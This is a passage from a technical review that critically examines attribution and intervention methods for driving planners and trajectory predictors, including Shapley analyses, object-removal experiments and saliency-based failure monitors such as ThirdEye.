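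The module works without access to the future, so its results also give some idea of how much of the hindsight gain is achievable in practice. QEANet's error fell from 1.053 to 1.042 metres, about an eighth of the gain from choosing neighbours in hindsight. This difference is no larger than the spread between training runs, and the error without neighbours fell by nearly as much. Jost and colleagues accept that the improvement does not come from better use of neighbours.

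The results for the other predictors are mixed. In the main benchmark on Waymo, the error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, but rose from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. However, the module made LAformer much less sensitive to noise in the recorded positions.

The module also made MTR and EDA less sensitive to deletions, whether or not the deleted road users mattered. For MTR, the change in error after deleting unmarked road users fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and after deleting marked ones from 61.7% to 58.1%. A filter that distinguished the two groups should reduce only the change for unmarked road users. However, the marked road users that were helpful in all five copies of MTR had a much larger average effect with the module than without it. Which neighbours were helpful still varied between retrained networks, and Jost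 and colleagues state that the module doesn't solve this problem.

### Why the two studies differ

Makansi and colleagues found that neighbours hardly mattered, while Jost and colleagues found that they mattered a good deal but inconsistently. Cancellation between helpful and harmful neighbours can't explain the earlier result, because that study's social score uses only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. The largest of several random values also tends to be positive, so a score near zero is even stronger evidence that the neighbours had almost no effect in either direction.

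Deleting neighbours from the input, without computing Shapley values, shows the same difference between the networks. On nuScenes, deleting all the neighbours left Trajectron++'s error unchanged but raised QEANet's by 6%. On Waymo, it raised MTR's by 28%. The Shapley results therefore differ mostly because the older predictors didn't use information about neighbours and the newer ones do.

The cause of the change is less clear. Trajectron++ merges all neighbours of the same type before using them, which might hide individual effects. But Makansi and colleagues also built a version with a separate edge for each neighbour, and its social score on nuScenes was close to zero too. Their results average over pedestrians and vehicles, whereas Jost and colleagues study predictions for vehicles, which may depend more on surrounding traffic. Running both analyses on one of the older and one of the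 newer networks, with the same targets, would settle the question.

### Detecting information from the future

Shapley values give stronger evidence when the right answer is known in advance. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, found such a case in predictors that take the autonomous vehicle's planned path as an input. A planner uses such a predictor to estimate how other drivers would react to a manoeuvre.

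These predictors learn from recordings in which the vehicle was reacting to other drivers. When a vehicle entered a roundabout without slowing, it was usually because the other driver was yielding, so the network can learn to infer yielding from the vehicle's path. If a planner proposes to enter aggressively, the network may predict that the other driver will yield, although that driver doesn't know the plan and may keep going. In a simulation of two cars approaching a crossing, Tang and colleagues found that a prediction of this kind implied the cars would never collide, but they sometimes collided when the vehicle carried out the plan.

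In their test, Tang and colleagues split the vehicle's six-second future path into three equal segments, treated the segments as players, and divided the accuracy of the forecast for the first two seconds among them. The second and third segments should get a value of zero, because a driver cannot react in the first two seconds to something the vehicle does later. To fill in a missing segment, they used samples from a separate predictor of the vehicle's path.

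They applied the test to Trajectron++ on nuScenes. One of its input channels encodes the vehicle's whole future path at once, so later movements can affect earlier predictions. They compared the original network with a version in which they blocked this channel. The values are average reductions in displacement error, in metres:

| Version | Seconds 0–2 | Seconds 2–4 | Seconds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
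| Original | 0.0148 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 |
| Channel blocked | 0.0053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, nearly 40% of the benefit came from future movements. The amounts are small on average and vary a lot between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the harm mainly in the few scenes with close interaction, but did not measure it in actual driving.

An ordinary accuracy benchmark would have ranked the original, faulty network higher. Both versions had an error of 1.61 metres for the closest of six paths, but the original had the better negative log-likelihood, 1.61 against 1.77. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks accept only predictors whose Shapley values for the later segments are below a small threshold. A predictor that passes could still mispredict how drivers react, but it would not be using this shortcut.

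### Agreement with driving experience

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, use a similar Shapley method very differently. They divide their own predictor's error on Waymo data among the map, the traffic signals, the neighbours and the target's own past. The inputs ranked in that order, with the map first. They write that this ranking agrees with human driving experience, and treat the agreement as evidence that the network has learned correctly.

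Makansi and colleagues found almost the opposite, with the target's past contributing far more than its neighbours. That ranking seems just as sensible, since a car's recent movement is an obvious guide to where it will go next. If either ranking would have counted as agreeing with experience, that agreement is not evidence in the network's favour. The dummy neighbour and the later path segments are better tests because a fault in the network could produce the wrong result, as happened with Trajectron++.

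Liu and colleagues say the past has a low value because it becomes redundant once the network has the map. But Shapley's symmetry axiom gives equal shares to two interchangeable inputs, so redundancy alone cannot explain why one ranks first and the other last. The ranking also mixes two kinds of average. Liu and colleagues average the values for the map and the past over all scenes, but for neighbours and signals they average only the largest value in each scene, which tends to raise those averages.

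An experiment that does not use Shapley values gives better support for part of the ranking. Liu and colleagues removed one component of the network at a time and measured the error again. The error rose from 0.850 metres to 1.245 without the map component, 1.084 without the signal component and 1.025 without the neighbour component, the same order as in the Shapley ranking. They did not run this test for the target's past, whose position in the ranking is the most surprising.

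## Intervention experiments on driving planners and game-playing agents

When a heatmap highlights a cyclist, it suggests that the planner's output depends on the cyclist. An engineer can test this by removing the cyclist, running the planner again and comparing the two plans. Deletion tests use the same operation to score attribution methods over many images, but an intervention can also test one claim about one model.

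Almost any edit to the image moves the plan slightly, so to interpret a shift, the engineer also needs to know how far the plan moves after an equally large edit somewhere unimportant, and how far it moves when the planner runs again on the same image. Several published experiments lack one or both of these comparisons.

### Steering networks and Atari games

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a test of this kind into a network that predicted steering from front-camera video. The network divided each frame into a 10-by-20 grid and gave every cell an attention weight. Adding attention barely changed accuracy. On seven hours of recorded driving, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention.

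Kim and Canny expected the attention maps to include regions that didn't affect the network's output. Road signs often stand where bushes also grow, so the network has to process a bush before it can rule out a sign. To filter out such regions, they grouped the attended points into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and ran the network again. They removed the blobs whose masking had no noticeable effect, which were 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

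Some of the discarded blobs may have influenced the steering. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to steer by, masking either one changes nothing and the filter discards both, as with the car and the pedestrian in the earlier braking example. Kim and Canny also describe the effect of masking as a loss of accuracy, but masking a region that pulls the steering in the wrong direction improves accuracy. A filter based on accuracy could therefore discard the region that an accident investigator needs to find.

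Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain programs that had learned to play Atari video games. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. In 40 of the claims, the researchers went beyond describing the highlighted areas and proposed what the program had learned, but they backed only 3 claims with further experiments. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could refute some of the claims, such as the claim that a program noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

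Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind. They used versions of the games that let an experimenter change the game's state, such as the position of a brick, before the software draws the screen. The edited images therefore look like ordinary frames, unlike images with blacked-out patches.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known claim, trained programs learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. If the program had learned about tunnels in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when they moved the wall to the left and became stronger when they moved it to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle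 together. They conclude that the program doesn't aim at every possible tunnel. However, they measured only saliency, not where the program sent the ball, so the program could be aiming at tunnels that the maps fail to highlight.

In a test on the maze game Amidar, Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers, and measured how the program's play changed. The score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. The program played worse after the changes, usually because it died earlier, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness stayed almost the same under all four changes, and its small variations correlated only weakly with the loss of points (0.04 to 0.27). Someone looking at the maps could not have told which changes would harm the program most.

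The remaining hypothesis came from watching the saliency maps during play. Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the program had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't confirm this. The correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign among the five enemies, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

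Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what a program might have learned, but can't explain its behaviour without further evidence. They recommend that each hypothesis name the highlighted object, what the program has learned about it, and the behaviour that should result, so that an experiment could refute it. For example, if the map highlights a cyclist, the hypothesis might be that the planner has learned to keep clear of cyclists and should therefore move over wherever the cyclist rides.

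### Painting objects out of street scenes

Alpamayo 1 is NVIDIA's open vision-language-action model for driving. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) investigated which objects influence its plans by removing them from the camera image one at a time. They picked the frame with the most detected objects from each nuScenes scene, then sampled 210 of these frames, with 6 to 32 objects each. An image generator replaced each object with a plausible background, which should avoid the unnatural look of black or blurred patches. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

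Alpamayo 1 doesn't compute a single fixed plan. It samples several trajectories at random, so Panda and colleagues averaged the samples for each image. They measured the effect of removing an object as the mean distance between the two averaged trajectories over the $T$ time steps of the plan:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\rVert_2$$

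They ran the whole experiment with three random seeds. For some types of object, the table gives the average shift in the plan and how often an object of that type caused the largest shift in its scene.

| Removed object | Number | Average shift (metres) | Ranked first in its scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 7.7% |
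| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 5.0% |

Panda and colleagues conclude that the patterns are reliable for whole classes of object but not for individual objects. The fire hydrant results give reason to doubt the claim about classes. Removing a hydrant shifted the plan more on average than removing a truck or a person, yet no hydrant ranked first in any scene. In every scene with a hydrant, removing some other object must have shifted the plan even more. A class average therefore partly reflects how easily the plan changes in the scenes where that class appears.

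The rankings within scenes avoid this problem, but only trucks and buses ranked first clearly more often than chance. There were 210 first places for 3,062 objects, so a random order would put an object first about 6.9% of the time. People and traffic lights barely exceeded this figure, and cars fell below it.

Trucks and buses are also the largest objects, so painting them out changes the most pixels. The objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those that ranked second. Large objects are often close to the vehicle, so the planner may have good reason to respond to them, but a larger edit could also change the plan more regardless of what it removes. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that changes more than the experimenter intended. Removing a bus does this because the image generator has to fill in the street behind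 it, and the planner may respond to that generated street. To separate these effects, the researchers could have repainted an equally large area of wall or empty road.

The comparison between red and green traffic lights is more convincing. Removing a red light shifted the plan by 0.758 metres on average, and removing a green one shifted it by 0.229 metres. Both are small, and painting them out should cause similar artefacts, so the size of the edit can't easily explain the difference. The model evidently responds to red lights. However, the comparison covers only 119 of the 531 lights, because the software could not determine the colour of the rest.

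### How much of the shift is chance

The rankings changed a great deal between the three runs. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. The images were the same in all three runs and only the random seed differed, so the instability must come from sampling. Panda and colleagues take it to mean that the model rarely relies on a single object, but a planner that relied only on the lead car could produce a similar exact-rank figure. The car would rank first every time and the other objects would change places at random. In a scene with 15 objects, about 7% would then keep their exact rank, close to the 5.7% for Alpamayo 1.

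The rankings are still more consistent than random rankings would be. The gap between an object's best and worst rank averaged 4.7 places, while random rankings would give a gap of about 7.5 places in a scene with 15 objects, which is about the average number.

Repeated runs on the unedited images would show directly how large the noise is, but Panda and colleagues do not report any. As a hypothetical example, suppose trajectories sampled from one image vary along the road with a standard deviation of one metre, and each average covers six of them. Two averages for the same unedited image would then differ by 0.46 metres on average, about as far as removing a person moved the plan in the experiment. The noise can't be this large everywhere, because a quarter of the removed cars moved the plan by less than 5.4 centimetres. But a minority of scenes with widely scattered samples would be enough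 to inflate the average shifts.

Panda and colleagues could settle the question by running the model on each original image once for each object in the scene, with new random samples each time, and ranking the resulting shifts as if each came from removing an object. Without this control, the finding that one object often stands out is hard to interpret. The largest shift in a scene was 2.43 standard deviations above that scene's average, which they describe as a disproportionate influence. But even if the shifts were only noise, the largest of 15 would typically be about two standard deviations above the average.

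Noise may also explain some of the results that Panda and colleagues find most surprising. In one scene a tennis racket ranked first, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the vehicle's path. The closest sampled trajectory moved nearer to the recorded one after 49.3% of the removals, which they cite as a sign that the model processes the scene as a whole. If most removals changed the accuracy at random, about half would improve it. In the experiment described earlier, Roelofs and colleagues got almost the same figure when they deleted irrelevant road users.

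The model contains a language model that passes information to a separate module, which generates the trajectory. In about 17% of the removals, the signal at the handover point barely changed, but the trajectory shifted substantially, by up to 1.18 metres. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object's influence bypassed this point. That may be right, but random sampling in the trajectory module would produce the same pattern. Runs on unedited images would help distinguish the two explanations.

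The inputs also differed from those in normal driving. Panda and colleagues gave the model one still image from the front camera and set the inputs from all the other cameras to zero. Blacking out most of the cameras undoes some of the benefit of realistic inpainting. It may also exaggerate the importance of objects in the front view, because no other camera shows them. In a still image, a pedestrian finishing a crossing can look much like one starting to cross, so the odd ranking of the two pedestrians may be due to the lack of video.

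Removing one object at a time can also miss real influences. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crossing in front of two red lights. Each is a reason to stop, so removing any one may leave the plan unchanged. They acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation of their method. Removing objects in pairs or larger groups would reveal these influences but would require many more edited images.

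### An experiment with control regions

*VLG-Drive* (November 2026) compares its interventions with controls. Its planner reads a grid of internal features computed from three cameras. As described earlier, the planner gives the cells along the planned route far more than a proportional share of its attention. The route command also changes which side camera gets more attention. When the command is to turn left, the front-left camera receives 36.9% of the total and the front-right camera 23.6%. When it is to turn right, the front-left camera receives 15.1% and the front-right camera 32.8%.

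To test whether the attention reflects what the plan depends on, the researchers replaced the features in some cells with the average features of the same camera and recomputed the plan. Replacing the 5% of cells with the most attention moved the plan by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved it by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% with the least attention moved it by 0.0009 metres. Replacing the cells along the route moved the plan by 0.414 metres, compared with 0.043 metres for a random set of the same size.

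In the paper's closed-loop tests, where the plans steer a simulated vehicle, small differences in how the graphics processor carried out its calculations changed the first plan by a few centimetres, even though the inputs were the same. Replacing random cells changed the plan by about as much as this noise, while replacing the most attended cells changed it far more, so the attention map does identify cells that matter to this planner.

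The tiny effect of the least attended cells is less informative, because the planner reads the grid only through attention and a cell with almost no weight can barely influence the plan. The experiment also covered just 12 scenes, three for each type of route command. It altered internal features, which already mix information from across the scene, so the result doesn't show that the planner would respond if the object at that position disappeared from the street.

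An investigator can also remove the object in a simulator and let the vehicle drive on, but would have to run the drive many times both with and without the object. When researchers repeated simulated drives with VLG-Drive under the same conditions, small initial differences grew as the drive went on. The average score over all scenarios was 25.9, and the score of a single drive varied with a standard deviation of 12 points. A crash that disappears when a pedestrian is removed might therefore also have disappeared in a repeat run with the pedestrian still there.

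### Driving models that hardly use the image

An attribution over an image shows which parts matter most relative to the others. Software usually scales the colours so that the highest value is the brightest, even if that value is small. A planner that barely uses its camera input can therefore produce a vivid heatmap.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found driving models that came close to this. The models take camera images and a text giving the vehicle's speed, recent path and navigation goal, then write out their reasoning about the scene and a trajectory. Song and colleagues trained several versions on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, and left out different inputs. They scored the plans over three seconds in open-loop tests, which compare them with recorded drives, and in closed-loop tests. The last two rows below use the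 same trained model as the first row, with part of its input or reasoning swapped at test time.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and text, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no text about the vehicle | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First version, images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
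| First version, contradictory decision in the reasoning | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The version without images scored as well as the complete one, and removing the text about the vehicle lowered scores far more than any other change. These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they show which information is enough to score well. The last two rows are stronger evidence about a single model, whose scores hardly changed when it received images of a different scene or when its written reasoning contained a driving decision that didn't fit the situation.

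Song and colleagues also measured attention in a version further trained with reinforcement learning. While it wrote the trajectory, the final layer placed 19.4% of its attention on the written reasoning, 27.0% on the text about the vehicle and 1.8% on the images. The low figure for images agrees with the swapping experiment. However, swapping the decision in the first model's reasoning lowered its scores by only about 0.2 points, so the 19.4% figure could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the reasoning guides the plan.

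In two further experiments, Song and colleagues changed the model's text input. When they added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the vehicle's speed, the end of the plan moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the vehicle. Some response is reasonable, because a planner should take its own speed into account, but such a strong one is not. They also mirrored the sideways part of the vehicle's recent path. In every case they examined, the model still wrote correct reasoning for a turn in one direction and then planned a path in the other.

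Two different plans can score equally well, so the scores leave some room for doubt. Measuring the distance between the plans before and after each swap would have been more direct. The benchmark also seems to require little vision over three seconds. Without written reasoning, the collision rate was 2.55% with images and 2.45% without them. Images might matter more in scenes where something unexpected happens. Most of the models were also fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, and driving models have advanced since then.

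At least one newer planner, VLG-Drive, doesn't share this dependence. Retraining it without the text describing the vehicle's past motion lowered its score on one benchmark only from 88.27 to 87.85, and its score on a harder one rose from 31.78 to 31.84. The planner could still infer motion from earlier camera frames. When a version that kept the text received only the current frame, the first score fell to 83.30.

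Before interpreting a heatmap over an image, an engineer should replace the whole image and check whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the heatmap can't explain the plan, even if it looks sensible.

### Attribution on a named landmark

When an instruction names an object, researchers can check whether attributions fall on that object. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, did this for eight models that guide robots along a route following written instructions. One instruction tells the robot to turn slightly left and move towards the black chair. Each of the 7,228 test samples contains an instruction, the current camera image, four earlier images, outlines of the named landmark and the correct next actions.

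Sun and colleagues computed attributions from attention weights, from gradients and from the product of the two. They counted the landmark as highlighted if its outline contained more attribution than at least about 95% of copies of the outline placed elsewhere in the image. The attributions highlighted the landmark in 11% to 65% of samples, depending on the model, the images and the method, which is more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

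But they had little to do with whether the robot chose a correct action. Sun and colleagues made 60 comparisons between correct and incorrect actions across models, image sets and attribution methods. The methods highlighted the landmark up to 4.6 percentage points more often for correct actions in some comparisons and up to 4.9 points less often in others. Only 2 of the 60 comparisons showed a statistically reliable positive link between correct actions and attribution on the landmark, and a few showed a reliable negative one. For one model, gradients gave a positive relationship and attention weights a negative one on the same samples.

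A weak link between attributions and correct actions doesn't prove that the attributions are wrong. If a corridor leads only straight ahead, moving forward is correct whether or not the model has recognised a landmark such as a chair. Sun and colleagues therefore also intervened on the images, filling the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image and measuring how much the model's output changed. They then did the same to a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and subtracted the second change from the first.

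The tests covered 23 combinations of model, output type and images, with one model's two output types counted separately. Blanking out the whole image changed the output in all 23, so the models do use their cameras. But editing the landmark had a reliably larger effect than editing the control region in only 6 of them. Correlations across samples between the attribution on the landmark and the response to editing it were also weak, ranging from 0.016 to 0.182 with a median of 0.047.

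These low figures may somewhat understate how well the attributions work. The coloured patch keeps the landmark's outline, so a model might still recognise a chair from its silhouette. The control region might cover a doorway that matters more for the next step than the chair does. With only one control region per sample, the measured difference is also noisy, which lowers any correlation. Still, a median of 0.047 is so low that a landmark's brightness on these heatmaps is almost useless for predicting how the model would respond to a change in the landmark.

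The VLG-Drive result conflicts with this less than it seems to. That experiment used the attention map to choose the cells and altered the features that the attention operated on. Sun and colleagues instead started from an object that a person would consider important and altered its pixels. An accident investigator who asks whether the planner responded to a particular pedestrian also starts from a chosen object, and the evidence for attributions is much weaker in that case.

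### Heatmaps published without an intervention

In *TuringPAI*, XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026) presents heatmaps for a driving model that the Chinese carmaker plans to install in its vehicles. The model takes video from seven cameras and plans a path of 72 points over six seconds. The team compressed the visual information that reaches the language model, then used Integrated Gradients to check whether the driving model still relied on the same visual cues.

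The main figure shows two left turns. In the daytime scene, the maps of both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night, they highlight the traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the car ahead, and attribution is weaker in the dark surroundings. The compressed version's map also highlights a road user at the front left who stands out less in the other version's map. The team suggests this may be an additional cue for the plan.

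The team describes the comparison as qualitative and reports no intervention to test these readings. All of these objects could plausibly influence a left turn, but the figure would probably look similar if some of them had no effect. As described earlier, Integrated Gradients can trace object outlines even in a partly scrambled network. If the baseline was black, the dark areas of the night scene would also receive little attribution, whatever the planner had learned.

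Other evidence in *TuringPAI* better supports the compression itself. On 436,000 test frames, the two versions' average and final position errors differed by at most 1.2%. This shows that they drive about equally well, but not that they rely on the same objects.

The team could test whether the additional road user affects the plan by painting that person out of every camera view, including earlier frames, and rerunning both versions of the model. If the person matters only to the compressed version, only that version's plan should change. As a control, the team could repaint an equally large area of empty pavement. The model produces 12 plans a second in the vehicle, so a hundred runs per scene would take less than ten seconds, although preparing the edited video would take longer.

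## Whether attribution patterns warn of planning errors

A heatmap could help predict planning errors even if it doesn't explain the planner's decisions. If a planner's heatmaps change shape shortly before it plans something dangerous, a monitor can detect the change without information about what the planner relies on. Suppose an attribution method merely traces edges, so its heatmaps explain none of the planner's decisions, and the planner drives badly in snow. Snow hides edges, so the heatmaps would grow fainter just when the planner is likely to fail, and would therefore predict failures well.

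An attribution map that faithfully shows what a planner relies on may still give no warning of an error. A planner that has learned the wrong speed for wet roads, for example, might rely on the same parts of the image in safe and dangerous scenes. Testing whether attribution maps work as an alarm therefore requires measuring how often the alarm is right and comparing it with alarms that need less computation.

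### ThirdEye

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) found that a network could predict PilotNet's steering errors better from saliency maps than from camera images. In *ThirdEye* (2022), Stocco, Nunes and colleagues built a monitor that needs no examples of failures. They tested it on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network, which drove laps in a simulator at 30 miles per hour.

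ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map for every camera frame and reduces it to a single score. The score is either the map's average brightness, the average change since the previous frame, or the error of a small network trained to compress and reconstruct maps from normal drives. In the best-performing setup, an alarm goes off if the highest score within a second exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of scores in normal sunny driving exceed it.

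The car left the track 349 times in 71 test laps. In 51 laps, DAVE-2 drove in unfamiliar weather or darkness. In the other 20, faulty versions of the network drove in sunshine and caused about two-thirds of the failures. The table compares SelfOracle, an older monitor that checks whether the camera images themselves look normal, with the monitor version that measures change between frames. Recall is the share of failures that an alarm preceded, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

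| Test | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty networks | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

ThirdEye missed almost no failures, but more than half of its alarms were false. Its recall was nearly the same one, two and three seconds before a failure. Stocco and colleagues count this as a strength, but it may mean that the scores detect a lasting condition, such as snow or a badly trained network, rather than an approaching failure. They offer a similar explanation for the faulty networks, whose internal uncertainty is always fairly high. A vehicle could use such an alarm to avoid driving in snow, but not to predict which bend it is about to miss.

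The alarm based on average brightness caught 89% of failures by detecting brightness above its threshold, although Stocco and colleagues had expected the maps to become fainter and more scattered before a failure. The score for change between frames may also measure less than its description suggests. The published formula averages signed differences, so the score stays the same when a bright patch moves from one lane marking to the other. The software may use absolute values instead, since the paper describes the scores as strictly positive. A follow-up study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), calls such scores promising but "only a proxy of the true uncertainty".

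### Three statistics from six cameras

DAVE-2 has one camera and outputs one steering angle. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues asked whether attributions could also warn of errors by planners that use six cameras and output whole trajectories. Their method combines the sufficiency and necessity scores described earlier. For a set $S$ of image patches, the combined score is

$$F(S) = -\lambda_1 \lVert P(x_S) - P(x) \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \lVert P(x_{\setminus S}) - P(x) \rVert_2$$

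Here $x_S$ is the input with only the patches in $S$ visible, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input without them, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term measures sufficiency and the second necessity.

Trying every set is impossible, so the method searches in two stages. First, it merges neighbouring patches into groups and repeatedly adds the group from any of the six images that raises $F$ most. Then it ranks the patches within each group in the same way, keeping all the earlier groups in place. A patch's attribution is how much adding it raises $F$.

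Yang and colleagues take the absolute values of these attributions, scale them to sum to 1 over all six images, and compute three statistics:

- *Entropy*, $H = -\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is a pixel's share of the attribution. It is high when the attribution covers many pixels evenly, and it falls by about 0.69 if the attribution covers half as many.
- *Spatial variance*, the average squared distance between the attribution in a camera image and its centre. Cameras with more attribution count for more.
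- *The Gini coefficient*, which measures imbalance between cameras. It is 0 if all six have equal shares and 5/6 if one camera has everything.

Two small bright spots at opposite edges of an image would have low entropy but high spatial variance. In practice the three statistics were almost unrelated, and no two had a rank correlation above 0.12 in absolute value.

Yang and colleagues tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. For each plan, they calculated the average displacement error from the human driver's path and checked whether the planned path would hit any recorded object. They then fitted simple regression models to predict each outcome from the three statistics. For comparison, they fitted the same models to three properties of the object layout: the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their imbalance between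 cameras.

They measured collision prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plan without one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision AUROC, attribution statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Collision AUROC, object layout | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
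| Collision AUROC, both | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.795 |
| Rank correlation with error, attribution statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Rank correlation with error, object layout | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.231 |
| Best single statistic for collisions | Entropy | Entropy | Spatial variance |

The results held up when Yang and colleagues fitted the models on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the rest, with AUROCs between 0.763 and 0.782. In the held-out scenes, flagging the tenth of plans with the highest predicted error found 40% to 42% of the plans that were actually in the worst tenth, about four times as many as random flagging would find. Flagging a fifth of the plans found 61% to 64% of the worst tenth.

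An engineer with 10,000 recorded plans to review could use such a list. It would make a poor alarm in a moving vehicle, because about six in ten of the flagged plans were not among the worst. With a rank correlation of 0.3, the statistics account for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking of errors. They are better at picking out the very worst plans than at ordering the rest.

All of these tests are open-loop, so no vehicle drove the plans. A "collision" means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of an object, even if a real driver would have moved out of the way. A large displacement error doesn't always mean the plan is dangerous either. If the human driver overtook a parked van, a plan to wait behind it would have a large error but might be safe.

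### Which direction means danger

Yang and colleagues expect a planner to be at risk when it relies on too little of its input, so low entropy, low spatial variance and a high Gini coefficient should be warning signs. Their results can't confirm this, because Yang and colleagues flipped signs in the tables so that larger values always mean higher risk, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives the original directions. The appendix also describes risky attribution as "concentrated, spatially diffuse, or unevenly distributed", but "spatially diffuse" would mean high variance, the opposite of the prediction in the introduction.

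This matters most for GenAD, where spatial variance is the best predictor. A reader can't tell whether attribution is tightly clustered or widely spread when GenAD's plans are dangerous. Stocco and colleagues expected scattered maps before a failure, while Yang and colleagues expected concentrated ones, and both monitors worked to some extent. A regression model uses whichever direction fits the data, so the AUROC of 0.77 is evidence for the alarm but not for the theory that over-reliance causes the errors.

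### Simpler explanations for the signal

The attribution statistics might still reflect a simple property of the scene that the object-layout controls miss. Yang and colleagues tested ten more controls in their appendix, such as the vehicle's speed and the number of approaching vehicles. For UniAD's trajectory error, speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.399, well above the 0.299 for all three attribution statistics together. Combining the ten controls with the statistics raised the correlation to 0.478, so attribution added some information that speed did not.

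On BridgeAD and GenAD, the ten controls did much worse than attribution. The result for collisions on GenAD looks odd, because the model with all ten controls had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance, while speed alone reached 0.648. A fitted model normally does about as well as its best input on the data used to fit it, so the comparison may understate how well the scene itself predicts errors.

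Yang and colleagues also left out the length and curvature of the planned path because these are so closely tied to displacement error. That is sensible for testing whether attribution merely reflects the scene. But a vehicle already has its planned path and can measure both without significant extra computation, so anyone building a monitor would want to know whether attribution adds anything to these measures.

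As a further check, Yang and colleagues computed the same statistics from maps made with another attribution method, RISE, and found a weaker signal. The table shows the collision AUROCs alongside each method's insertion and deletion scores. It includes EAGLE, which runs the full search without first grouping the patches, but Yang and colleagues did not compute risk statistics from its maps.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample | Collision AUROC |
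|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 | 0.642 |
| | Two-stage search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 | 0.768 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 | – |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 | 0.651 |
| | Two-stage search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 | 0.770 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 | – |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 | 0.728 |
| | Two-stage search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 | 0.765 |
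| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 | – |

The two-stage search beats RISE on every score, but it has an advantage because it chooses patches by keeping and removing them, which is also how the tests score the maps. Yang and colleagues describe its faithfulness as much closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's. This is true of most results, but on UniAD its insertion score is closer to RISE's.

They suggest that RISE predicts risk less well because its maps are less faithful, but the evidence for this is thin. RISE's insertion score falls furthest behind on GenAD, where its AUROC is nearly as good as that of the two-stage search. The deletion scores fit the suggestion better, but three planners are too few to settle it. Computing the statistics from EAGLE's maps would test it directly, since more faithful maps should give better warnings if the suggestion is right. Computing them from an edge detector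 that ignores the planner would also help. If those statistics predicted collisions just as well, the signal would come from the images.

### Faster warnings without attribution

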